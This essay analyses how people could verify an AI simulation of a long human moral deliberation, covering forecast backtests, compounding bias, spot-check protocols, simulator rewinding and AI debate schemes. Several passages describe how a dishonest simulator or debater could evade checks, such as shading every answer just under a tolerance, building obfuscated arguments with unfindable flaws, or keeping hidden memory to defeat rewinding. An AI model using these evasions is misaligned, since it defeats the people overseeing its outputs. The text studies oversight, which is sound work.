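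In the most discussed result, GPT-4o predicted that acceptance of same-sex relations would keep rising, as it had for decades, but acceptance fell. The chapter reports a 17-point fall, from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. The survey's counts contradict the 72%. In 2022, 1,377 of the 2,249 people who gave an opinion chose "not wrong at all", which is 61%, and in 2021 the figure was 62%. (The counts are unweighted, but weighting is unlikely to add 11 points.) So the fall was about six points. Ghenis's preprint uses the correct 62% for 2021 in its sample prompt, so the mistake may be confined to the chapter's text. But the chapter doesn't list the individual forecasts, so readers can't use it to recompute the averages.

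Some of the fall may come from a change in survey methods. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* warns that changes seen in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may result from methods introduced during the pandemic, when much of the survey moved online. But Gallup found a similar reversal. Its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and was 62% in 2026, with most of the decline among Republicans.

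Leakage is a smaller problem here than in most backtests. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and interviewers began collecting the 2024 answers in April 2024, so the model can't have seen them. It may well have seen the 2022 results, which came out in May 2023. The straight line used only data up to 2021, so the comparison may favour GPT-4o slightly. GPT-4o missed the reversal even though Gallup had recorded its own drop before the model's training data ended.

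Three years is also less than a third of one simulated generation. Ghenis extends the forecasts to 2100, arguing that long-term trends may be more predictable than short-term movements. The 80% interval for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2100 is 22 points wide, narrower than the 26-point interval for 2030. It is hard to believe that American opinion in 2100 can be predicted more precisely than opinion in four years' time.

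### Whether past opinion change resembles reflection

Ghenis hopes that such forecasts could eventually show what humanity would value after long reflection. One can object that most opinion change doesn't come from reflection. *Sexual morality* separates differences between people born in different years from changes that affect everybody at once, and the differences between birth years account for more of the trend on most of its questions. Over 70% of Americans born in 1900 thought premarital sex was wrong, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s. Much of the overall decline came from older people dying rather than from anyone changing their mind. The recent reversal on same-sex relations, which Gallup links to a campaign by conservative leaders, doesn't look much like the calm weighing of arguments either. A model could learn to predict how deaths and political campaigns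 shift opinion without learning where a good argument leads.

The objection is strong against using the forecasts as a stand-in for reflection, but weaker against backtesting a simulator. The example run lasts 400 years, so its participants also die and are replaced by people who grew up with different assumptions. A simulator that can't reproduce how a new generation differs from its parents will get that part of the run wrong. Same-sex relations are a partial exception to the pattern, since changes across all birth years contributed substantially to the trend.

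Better backtests would separate the two abilities. Researchers could tell a date-limited simulator about the wars, inventions and elections after its cutoff and ask only how opinion responded, so that it wouldn't fail merely for not foreseeing a pandemic. They could also use written records of past arguments, such as the British parliamentary debates in Luo and colleagues' training text. If a future model's training left out some of those debates, researchers could give it the opening speeches and compare the replies and votes it predicts with the real ones. This wouldn't test pure reflection, because Members of Parliament had parties and careers to think of, but it would directly test whether a simulator can follow an argument among people who take for granted things that hardly anyone believes today.

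## Whether faithful steps add up to a faithful outcome

A simulator can imitate people closely in every generation and still get the verdict badly wrong. Suppose the simulated groups in each generation come out half a percentage point more favourable to the handover than real groups would with the same briefings. If each generation passes its whole gap on to the next, the gaps add up to 20 points after 40 generations. If the simulation then ends with 58% in favour, a human deliberation would have ended with 38%.

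Half a point is not a pessimistic assumption. The agents in Shao's replay of logic-puzzle discussions reached full consensus at least 34 points more often than people did. But half a point is too small for the checkers to see. Even if they treat each of their 3,600 panellists' votes as a separate observation, and know the simulated share exactly, the standard error is √(0.25/3,600) = 0.83 points, which is larger than the lean itself. For an 80% chance of detecting the lean they would need

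n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 78,000 people

This is still optimistic, because people who have argued for a week influence one another's votes. If votes on the same panel have a correlation of 0.2, the number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, to about 250,000.

### How much of a gap survives

The 20-point total depends on each generation passing on exactly what it inherits. Groups might instead question the findings in their briefings and undo part of the error, or build on them and make it worse. Let *a* be the fraction of a gap that one generation hands to the next. After 40 generations, a lean of half a point per generation has grown to

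0.5 × (1 + a + a² + … + a³⁹)

| Fraction passed on (*a*) | Gap after 40 generations | What humans would have concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 2.5 points | 55.5% in favour |
| 0.95 | 8.7 points | 49.3% in favour |
| 1.00 | 20 points | 38% in favour |
| 1.02 | 30.2 points | 27.8% in favour |

If each generation corrects a fifth of the gap it inherits, the lean hardly matters. Correcting only a twentieth cuts the total to less than half of what it would otherwise be, but the simulation still ends with the wrong majority. Leans in random directions do much less harm. When *a* is 1, forty independent leans of about half a point typically add up to only three points.

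So a checker who knows the size of the local errors still doesn't know the size of the final one. That also requires knowing how sensitive the whole process is to errors in its parts. (Mathematicians call a limit on this kind of sensitivity a Lipschitz condition.)

### Robust processes

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines when someone can check the result of a long process that consults people, without consulting them all again. The paper models the process as a program that can question an oracle, a black box that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. In a reflection, the oracle is a panel of real people who receive a briefing and a question from the program and return a finding.

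A process is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In a reflection, later questions depend on earlier answers, so each change can affect what is asked next. Suppose someone changes a few of the findings that real panels would reach in generation 1. The program then writes the generation 2 briefings from the changed findings, and real panels hold those sub-debates. A few of their findings are changed too, and this continues to generation 40. The process is ε-robust if the verdict stays the same however the changes are distributed, as long as they affect at most a fraction ε of all the findings.

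Only direct changes count towards the limit. If one altered finding in generation 1 leads real panels to reach 3,000 different findings later, that counts as one change, and a robust process has to absorb all its consequences.

With this definition, a limited number of spot checks can support a conclusion about the verdict. Chen and colleagues' most efficient method for robust processes has three steps:

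1. The operators publish the root of a hash tree containing every briefing and finding.
2. They prove cryptographically that the declared program, taking the recorded findings as given, produces the recorded briefings and the reported verdict.
3. The checkers pick 2/ε sub-debates at random, put each one to the oracle, and reject the verdict if any answer differs from the record.

If the verdict is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded findings must be wrong, because fewer errors couldn't have changed it. A random sample of 2/ε findings then has at least a 1 − e⁻² (86%) chance of including a wrong one. Repeating the sampling lowers the risk of missing every wrong finding.

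The number of human answers needed depends on ε, not on the length of the reflection. The result also addresses an earlier worry about spot checks, that panels working from the simulator's briefings only show what people would do from a starting point the simulator chose. That is enough in a robust process, because if nearly all the findings match what real panels would conclude from the recorded briefings, the verdict must be the one a fully human process would have reached.

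In the example run, changing 2,001 findings in the last generation reverses the majority, so the process can tolerate at most 2,000 changes in a million, or 0.2%. The checkers would therefore need at least 1,000 panels. If gaps grow by 2% per generation, about 920 changes in generation 1 would reverse the verdict, and the checkers would need about 2,200 panels.

The method is secure only against cheats with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any cheat, but it needs more human answers, roughly in proportion to the number of levels in the process, which would mean about 40 times as many here. Their third method needs only one oracle answer. It works if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at so few points that comparing them at one random point will almost certainly expose a false one.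 Nobody has shown that human judgement has any such structure.

No efficient check of this kind can exist in general for processes that aren't robust. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan, and explain the intuition behind it. If the output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, and the answers follow no pattern, a checker has to examine them all. For instance, a reflection might approve the handover only if all million findings were favourable. A single false finding would then change the verdict, and the checkers would have to repeat almost the whole debate to be confident of finding it.

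### Why people make a poor oracle

The theorems assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. Human panels disagree with each other about 20% of the time, so even a perfectly faithful simulator would fail the third step almost immediately.

The obvious remedy is to define the oracle's answer as the finding that most panels would reach. If 88% of panels would say yes to a question, the majority among 15 panels would be wrong only about once in 8,000. But using 15 panels for each of 1,000 sub-debates would require 180,000 people, and there would still be a 12% chance of wrongly rejecting a faithful simulator. More evenly divided questions would need many more panels.

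The simulator would also have to record the majority finding of many simulated groups each time, since a single group would reach a different finding in 12% of cases. This would change the reflection, because later generations would no longer inherit the occasional unusual finding that might have started a new line of thought in a human deliberation.

This noise is also why detecting such a small lean takes so many people. A lean of half a point produces 125 wrong findings per generation, or 5,000 in the whole record. Checking 1,000 random findings against an oracle that never varied would catch at least one of them 99% of the time. But human panels vary enough that the same checks would also produce about 200 mismatches by chance, and the few caused by the lean would be indistinguishable from those.

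The oracle must be available, too, and for the later generations the checkers can't convene one.

### Rewinding the simulator

Guan and colleagues make the method less demanding by having checkers save the AI's complete state, ask it a question, restore the saved state, and ask another, which they couldn't do with a person. The restored AI has no trace of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on it. Its answer to every possible question is settled when the checkers save the state, just as if it had published the whole record. The method therefore needs no hash tree and no assumption about which mathematical problems are hard, and it works even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers is still proportional to 1/ε, without the extra factor for the number of generations.

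Rewinding can also be faster than cryptographic commitments. When Guan and colleagues made this substitution in an existing proof system, producing a proof took about half as long.

The main experiment used images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from only six pixels of an image and is right about 59% of the time. The process showed it many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether a majority of its guesses supported a particular digit. The checker needed a median of about 76 oracle answers to bring the risk of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, and that number stayed about the same as the number of guesses rose from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

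The number stayed so low because these processes were robust, meaning that typically around 30% of the answers could change without affecting the result. If only 0.2% could change, as in the example run, the same level of certainty would take about 14,000 panels. Guan and colleagues also selected images for which the process was robust, and they acknowledge that for a simple majority a checker could do about as well by sampling some answers, without a proof. The method is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers, as in a reflection, but their experiment included no such process.

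Rewinding is secure only if the AI keeps no memory outside the saved state. The AI could adapt its later answers to earlier questions if it left a note in a file that the checkers don't restore, sent a message to another machine, or had help from a human operator who read the questions as they arrived. To prevent this, the checkers would need to run the simulator on hardware they control, which the simulator's owners may refuse to allow. A public root doesn't require control of the hardware, so it is more practical for most outsiders, as long as nobody can break the hash function.

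### Whether moral deliberation is robust

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human. They reason that people make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few of their answers changed doesn't mean much. A designer can also add redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Chen and colleagues leave open which real tasks are robust.

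This is convincing for random mistakes but much less convincing for arguments. For example, one group in generation 5 might realise that a digital mind could copy itself before an election, so giving digital minds equal votes would hand permanent control to whoever makes the most copies. Other groups read about this in their briefings, and by generation 12 most of them oppose an unconditional handover. Removing that one finding might change the verdict, in which case the process would not be robust to even one change in a million, but only because the participants had listened to a good argument. A process whose verdict could never change because of a single contribution would be easier to check, but that verdict couldn't depend on anything that only one group had noticed.

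A defender of robustness can reply that good arguments come up more than once. If each sub-debate has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the argument about copying, and the first group's finding is lost, another group will think of it about four generations later on average, and the deliberation will reach the same outcome slightly late. But if the chance is one in a million, there is a 42% chance that nobody will think of it again in the remaining 35 generations.

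Even the more common argument doesn't make the process robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because their definition covers the worst possible choice of changes. The argument would come up about ten times in the whole run, so someone allowed 2,000 changes could remove it every time. A thousand randomly chosen panels would have only a 1% chance of landing on any of those ten sub-debates. A complete record and valid proofs would stop the operators from deleting those sub-debates, but wouldn't help if a flaw in the simulator kept it from ever producing the argument, which could change the verdict just as much.

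It may help to separate finding arguments from judging them. A reflection could accept arguments from anyone, including opponents of the verdict, and put each one to many groups. The judging would be fairly robust because it averages over many groups' findings. The search for arguments would remain fragile, but outsiders could contribute to it. An opponent who thinks the simulation missed an argument could write it down and ask the operators to continue the run with it in the briefings.

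### Altering findings and continuing the run

The checkers can use the same approach to estimate how sensitive a run is. They take the record from the end of generation 10, change 1,250 randomly chosen findings from "against" to "in favour", and let the simulator continue. This change raises that generation's share in favour by five points. If the final verdict moves by only one point, each of the 30 later generations must have passed on about 95% of the gap, since 5 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 1.

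They also need control runs, because changing even one word in a briefing can alter all the later transcripts. In the controls, they reword 1,250 findings without changing their meaning. If chance typically moves a verdict by one point, ten altered runs and ten controls would measure the effect with a standard error of about 0.45 points. Each continuation repeats three quarters of the reflection, so the whole test would take as much computation as 15 complete runs.

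Changing findings at random shows how sensitive the verdict is on average, but robustness depends on the worst case. The checkers can look for worse cases by changing the findings that later briefings cite most often, or by asking opponents which ones to change. If they find 50 changes that reverse the verdict, the process isn't robust. Such changes may exist even if the checkers don't find them, because nobody can try every combination of findings in a record of a million.

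A more basic problem is that the simulator writes the continuations. The 95% describes how simulated groups respond to an altered history, and real groups might respond differently. If simulated participants defer to their briefings more than people do, small changes will seem to have lasting effects that they wouldn't have in a human deliberation. If participants always return to the model's default opinion, the process will look robust only because the discussion has no effect on the outcome. The wording of the prompt also strongly affected how readily Jang and colleagues' agents changed sides, so operators may be able to get almost any level of sensitivity they want.

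Human groups could provide a partial check. The checkers could start half of their 60 five-group chains from the original finding and half from its opposite, then measure how far apart the two sets ended up. If each group passed on 80% of the difference, 33 of the original 100 points would remain after five groups. At 95%, 77 points would remain, and at 98%, 90 would. With 30 chains on each side, the checkers could distinguish 80% from the two higher rates, but could hardly distinguish 95% from 98%. Over 40 generations, the difference between those two rates would change the verdict by several points.

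### When human groups diverge

All of this assumes that there is one outcome a human deliberation would have reached. Experiments with parallel groups give some reason to doubt it.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), let 14,341 people listen to songs they didn't know and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. The researchers split the rest among eight separate copies of the market, where they could see how often earlier participants in the same copy had downloaded each song. The same song could become a hit in one copy and fail in another. Stronger signals of what others had chosen made success more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other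 result was possible.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) is the closest human equivalent to altering a record and letting it continue. Partway through the experiment, researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so that participants saw the least popular songs at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best eventually recovered. The distortion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its eventual popularity.

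Choosing a song is different from deliberating about morality. Participants saw download counts but heard no reasons, and there's little at stake in liking a bad song. But political opinions can diverge in a similar way. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Michael Macy and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans about unfamiliar issues in several parallel worlds. Participants could see which party's supporters had tended to agree so far in their world. A position that became Democratic in one world could become Republican in another, depending on what the first few people happened to say. This experiment didn't involve any discussion either. Discussion might make the groups' views converge, or it might give them better reasons to keep disagreeing.

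If long human deliberations diverge like this, they are not robust, so the theorems don't apply to them. It is also unclear what a faithful verdict would be. Suppose that parallel human reflections on the handover would average 47% in favour, with a standard deviation of ten points. A result of 58% would be ordinary, and about 38% of these histories would end with a majority in favour. There would be no single human outcome to match, so the simulator would have to match the whole distribution, with about 38 of every 100 runs favouring the handover. A simulator whose runs always fell within a point or two of each other would be unfaithful even if its average were right.

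Operators should therefore publish many complete runs, and say before they start what they'll do if the runs disagree. For an irreversible decision, they might require a majority in favour in 95 of 100 runs. This would prevent them from acting on a chance result, though a simulator biased heavily enough towards the handover would still pass. Checkers have no set of human histories to compare with the spread of outcomes.

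The music experiment also suggests a way to make the outcome less dependent on luck. Briefings could include the arguments from earlier generations but leave out how many groups accepted them, so later groups would have less reason to follow an early majority. But participants would lose a useful signal about which arguments had survived scrutiny, so operators would have to decide before the run whether to include the counts.

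### The objection to counterfactual values

Christiano's 2012 formula defined an AI's goal by what a modelled person would eventually say. He later became reluctant to define values by any counterfactual, including what people would have said if they had stayed safe. He preferred to rely on what people conclude in the real world, while AI protects them and helps them think. The AI would then mainly need to make predictions about people much like those who will really exist. Ideally, nobody involved could work out that they were a hypothetical person whose job was to settle someone else's values.

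Simply defining values as whatever people end up believing would give an AI a reason to manipulate them. Christiano's tentative answer was to have people judge the process in small steps. At each step they look at the person they have become and estimate how much of what they valued was lost in the change. Once they are wise enough to judge the AI's work as a whole, they give it a final score, and the AI's goal is

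U = final score × (1 − loss₁) × (1 − loss₂) × …

Because the steps multiply, one disastrous step, such as replacing a person with a robot accomplice, ruins the total however good the later steps are. Small losses also compound, much as small biases do in a simulation. If people lose 0.1% of what they value each year, 67% is left after 400 years.

One commenter worried that an AI could change people's deliberation in ways too small to notice, and that these changes would compound until people approved of whatever the AI did. Christiano hoped that any tampering serious enough to corrupt the final judgement would receive a score near zero when it happened. He admitted that this requires the people judging each step to understand everything relevant that the AI understands, which he regarded as the main unsolved problem. A real reflection guided by AI can therefore drift unnoticed, just as a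 simulated one can.

Another commenter defended hypothetical reflection. A real deliberation takes place in a world that AI is already shaping according to what it currently believes people want, so its early mistakes can affect the outcome. A hypothetical deliberation can be a fixed program that the AI cannot influence. The AI can then correct a wrong first guess about the program's result by computing more carefully later. A simulation could also spare people the time a real reflection would take and the bad things that might happen to them during it. But the commenter also thought that an imitation must have no important tendencies that the original people lacked, and that only an exact copy would clearly meet this standard. If the world were already safe, people would have time to learn how to build an efficient imitation that met it.

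The path-dependence experiments strengthen Christiano's objection, because "what humanity would have concluded" may describe many different conclusions. A real reflection would also depend on luck, but it would produce one history, and the people who have to live with the result would have taken part in it. People would need some other reason to accept a simulated verdict drawn from a wide range of possible histories. Christiano left room for people in the real world to choose to hand the question to a digital process that predicts what hypothetical people would decide. The verdict's authority would then come from their choice, and they would still want to know whether the simulator had done what they asked.

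## Letting two AIs dispute the record before human judges

If someone has rigged one sub-debate in a million, 300 panels that each check a randomly chosen sub-debate have a 0.03% chance of checking the rigged one. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 400 years to read the whole record. An AI could read it much faster and, given knowledge of how people argue, could identify which sub-debate the checkers should give to a panel.

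The checkers have no more reason to trust that AI than to trust the simulator, so researchers have proposed using two AIs with opposite goals. The defender argues that the record is faithful. The challenger wins if it can show that some step isn't faithful. Humans judge only the step the challenger names.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the defender writes down the result of each step in a calculation, and the challenger gives the number of a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation has s steps, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, which cover the step's number, its result and its two inputs. For a million steps that is 23 bits. A sub-debate is far bigger than a single logical operation, but the judges would still need only one briefing and one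 transcript, however long the record. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest challenger never overlooks a flaw.

In most proposals for AI debate, human judges have to decide for themselves which AI is right about the disputed step. A simulated reflection has an advantage because the dispute is about what people would have said, and the checkers can convene a panel to find out.

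### Debating one sub-debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too complicated for humans to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

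Suppose the challenger disputes sub-debate 18,204, from generation 1, in which twelve simulated participants discussed whether it would be wrong to switch off a digital mind that has asked to keep running, and concluded that it would. The challenger argues that most real groups would have concluded the opposite. It points to participant 7, a farmer who insists for most of the session that digital minds are machines, then drops the objection after a single reply. The defender answers that the reply came from the participant the farmer had agreed with most. The challenger responds that the farmer had rejected the same argument from her an hour earlier. The judges can check each of these statements by reading a page or two.

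Irving and colleagues argue by analogy with complexity theory that, if both agents play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Without debate, the judge can handle only NP problems, whose solutions are quick to check. In their first experiment, two agents revealed pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

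In the dispute over sub-debate 18,204, the checkers can also ask both sides to predict what share of human panels would reach the recorded finding. Say the defender predicts 88% and the challenger predicts 40%. The checkers hold the sub-debate with 15 panels and uphold the record if at least ten agree with it. If the defender's figure is right, the record fails this test less than 1% of the time. If the challenger's figure is right, it passes about 3% of the time. The checkers' 300 panels would be enough for 20 such disputes.

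This catches only large errors in single steps. If the simulator is biased half a point towards the handover in every sub-debate, the challenger cannot point to a faulty step, because no step is wrong by enough for 15 panels to notice.

### Questioning copies that cannot confer

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe 2019 experiments in which people took the place of the AIs and debated physics puzzles. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and made vague statements whose meaning they could settle later.

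The researchers used cross-examination to deal with vagueness. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy doesn't know what has been said since. With human debaters, the researchers had to approximate this by using teams of two. With a language model, deleting the later messages from its input is enough.

In the example, the defender has stated that the participants in sub-debate 18,204 were "open to persuasion". When the challenger objects that the farmer gave in too easily, the defender explains that people like these often change their minds. When the challenger objects that participant 3 never changed position, the defender explains that being open only means being willing to listen. So the challenger questions two copies of the defender, both saved when it made the statement. It mentions the farmer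 to one and participant 3 to the other, and asks each how many members of a real group would have changed sides. If one answers seven and the other two, the judges can see that the defender had nothing definite in mind.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The early theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped this assumption for the honest debater. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only moderately more computation than the original task took, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs much less than either.

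One of their protocols also allows for human judges who disagree with one another. Applied to the reflection, it goes through the sub-debates in order:

1. The defender states the probability that a human panel with this briefing would answer yes. For sub-debate 18,204, it gives 0.88.
2. Each side gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.71 and 0.64 give 0.35. The result is random as long as one side's number is.
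3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the finding is yes. Here 0.35 is below 0.88, so the group finds that switching off the mind would be wrong, and later briefings use this finding.
4. The challenger either accepts the probability or stops the debate to dispute it.
5. If the challenger stops the debate, human judges answer this one question many times. The challenger wins if the share of yes answers differs from 0.88 by at least a set tolerance, and otherwise the defender wins.

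If the challenger never stops the debate, the last finding is the verdict. The operators would have to design the run this way from the start, with a probability for every sub-debate, but the reflection would keep the unusual findings that a rule recording only the majority view would lose.

A dishonest defender could still shade every probability by slightly less than the tolerance. The proof therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far small shifts in human answers can move the output. A process is K-Lipschitz if, for any change in how people answer,

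change in the probability of the verdict < K × largest change in the probability of any one answer

If K is 2, for instance, shifting every answer by up to one point moves the probability of the verdict by less than two points. The judges have to measure the disputed probability more precisely as K grows. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so measuring K times as precisely takes K² times as many judgments. The number of judgments doesn't depend on the length of the reflection.

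### Twenty million judgments

The published protocol sets d = 150K, a tolerance of 1/(4d), and a number of judgments

r = 192 · d² · ln 100

At K = 1, d is 150, the tolerance is 1/600 (0.17 percentage points), and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million judgments. Each judgment in the example takes a panel of 12, so the checkers would need about 239 million people to settle what a human group would think about switching off one digital mind. Holding every sub-debate in the record once would take only a million panels.

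K = 1 is also optimistic for a long reflection, because it means that small errors hardly build up. A lean of half a point per generation grew to 2.5 points when each generation corrected a fifth of the gap it inherited, so K was at least 5. The lean grew to 20 points when no generation corrected any of the gap, so K was at least 40.

| K | Tolerance, in percentage points | Judgments of the disputed step |
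| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 19.9 million |
| 5 | 0.03 | 497 million |
| 40 | 0.004 | 31.8 billion |

This effort guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require running the debate about 131 times and taking the majority result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues weren't trying to make the constants small, and the computer-checked version of their proof uses different ones. Measuring an evenly divided question to within 1/600 takes about 346,000 panels by the usual formula for a 95% margin of error. That is far fewer than 19.9 million, but still more than a thousand times as many as the checkers have.

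The theorem describes how the number of human judgments grows. Even when a theorem guarantees a "constant" number, readers need to work out the constant before they know whether anyone could use the method. Twenty million judgments would be less than a ten-millionth of the discussion in the reflection MacAskill imagined, but for a reflection with a million sub-debates, they would take more work than holding all the sub-debates again.

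### Flaws that neither side can locate

Doubly-efficient debate also requires the defender to write out the whole process in steps that people can judge. The example run does this, but a simulator might skip the transcripts and calculate the outcome by a shortcut, like the "Hard Reflection" that a LessWrong commenter imagined. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when the AI's own calculation is short, a version that humans can judge may be far too long to produce. The debaters then have to split the question into smaller claims and expand only the ones they dispute.

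*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that in tests of this kind of debate with people, a dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. Their simplified example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. If the debaters keep splitting the ranges, almost every claim the judge checks will be true.

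The defender might divide the reflection's 400 years into 40 claims, each stating that one decade would have gone as the simulator predicted. The challenger may have good reason to think the verdict is wrong, but can only report that each claim, taken alone, is probably true. The judges would see the same thing if the verdict were right and a dishonest challenger were inventing doubts.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can construct such arguments by repeatedly picking a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending the truth or has many false claims to use. Barnes and Christiano could construct hard-to-spot examples for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments had a related problem, because judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a small claim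 to choose the right side. They concluded that a long argument deserves trust only if a random search would find its flaws, either because it is short enough or because it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. Chen and colleagues' robust processes meet the second condition.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the defender, called the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The challenger, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one a human can judge. The prover earns points in proportion to the size of the errors it exposes.

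Suppose the prover's argument needs ten claims to be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but don't know which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument a 0% chance. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so it exposes an error of only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error there is at most one percentage point. An obfuscated argument therefore earns the prover very little.

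But an honest prover may earn very little too. If its argument needs all ten claims and all ten are true, a dishonest estimator can give the same 90% estimates, and the prover can expose only the same ten-point errors. The protocol therefore works only when the honest argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do, ρ is 4, because the conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. An estimator who denies that conclusion must be off by at least 25 points on some study, which the prover can expose.

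By the same reasoning, the final count in the example reflection has a ρ of about 7, since 2,001 of the 14,500 favourable findings would have to change. The protocol rejects correct arguments that aren't stable enough, which is a safe mistake to make before an irreversible decision.

Chen, Li and Xun, three of the co-authors, found and fixed an error in the first version of the main theorem. That version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each claim on its own, which allows for errors that occur together. Suppose each of the 14,500 favourable findings has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 1,450 findings will be wrong and the majority will almost certainly survive. Now suppose instead that there is a 72% chance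 that 2,001 randomly chosen findings are wrong together and a 28% chance that none are. Each finding still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the majority is probably false. Errors that occur together are a serious risk in a reflection because a single model may write every transcript.

Under the corrected theorem, the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, and with ten claims the factor is about a billion. The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so it gives little assurance to people checking a single verdict.

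*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for every individual question and makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other side does. The challenger first checks whether the defender's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, and wins immediately if it is. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that claim. The challenger doesn't need to know which claims are false. If the claimed majority for the handover is false, a random choice among the 14,500 favourable findings picks a wrong one at least 13.8% of the time.

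The guaranteed chance of catching a false claim is ρ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 7.25, that is 13.8% for one level and 1.9% for two. If the debate had to go back through all 40 generations this way, the guaranteed chance would be less than one in 10³⁴. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judges only by asking them questions. So when nobody can locate the flaw, a challenger can do no more than a well-designed spot check.

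### Whether debate helps human judges

Panels can't settle every dispute. For a sub-debate in generation 30, nobody alive has the required upbringing, so human judges would have to decide which AI argued better. The evidence on whether they can do this is mixed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates about a text didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. A 2024 study found that debate between stronger language models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text. Another study that year found that without the hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the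 judge answer directly. These comparisons also made consultancy look bad because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. These are the percentages of correct judgments:

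| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, single judges | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate clearly improved the judgments, but only 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) answered correctly, and guessing would be right half the time. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help the judges further, so checkers would do better to collect separate votes. They could also give more weight to confident judges, since those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, although they gave only 28% of the answers.

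Replacing the human judges with cheaper AI ones would be risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

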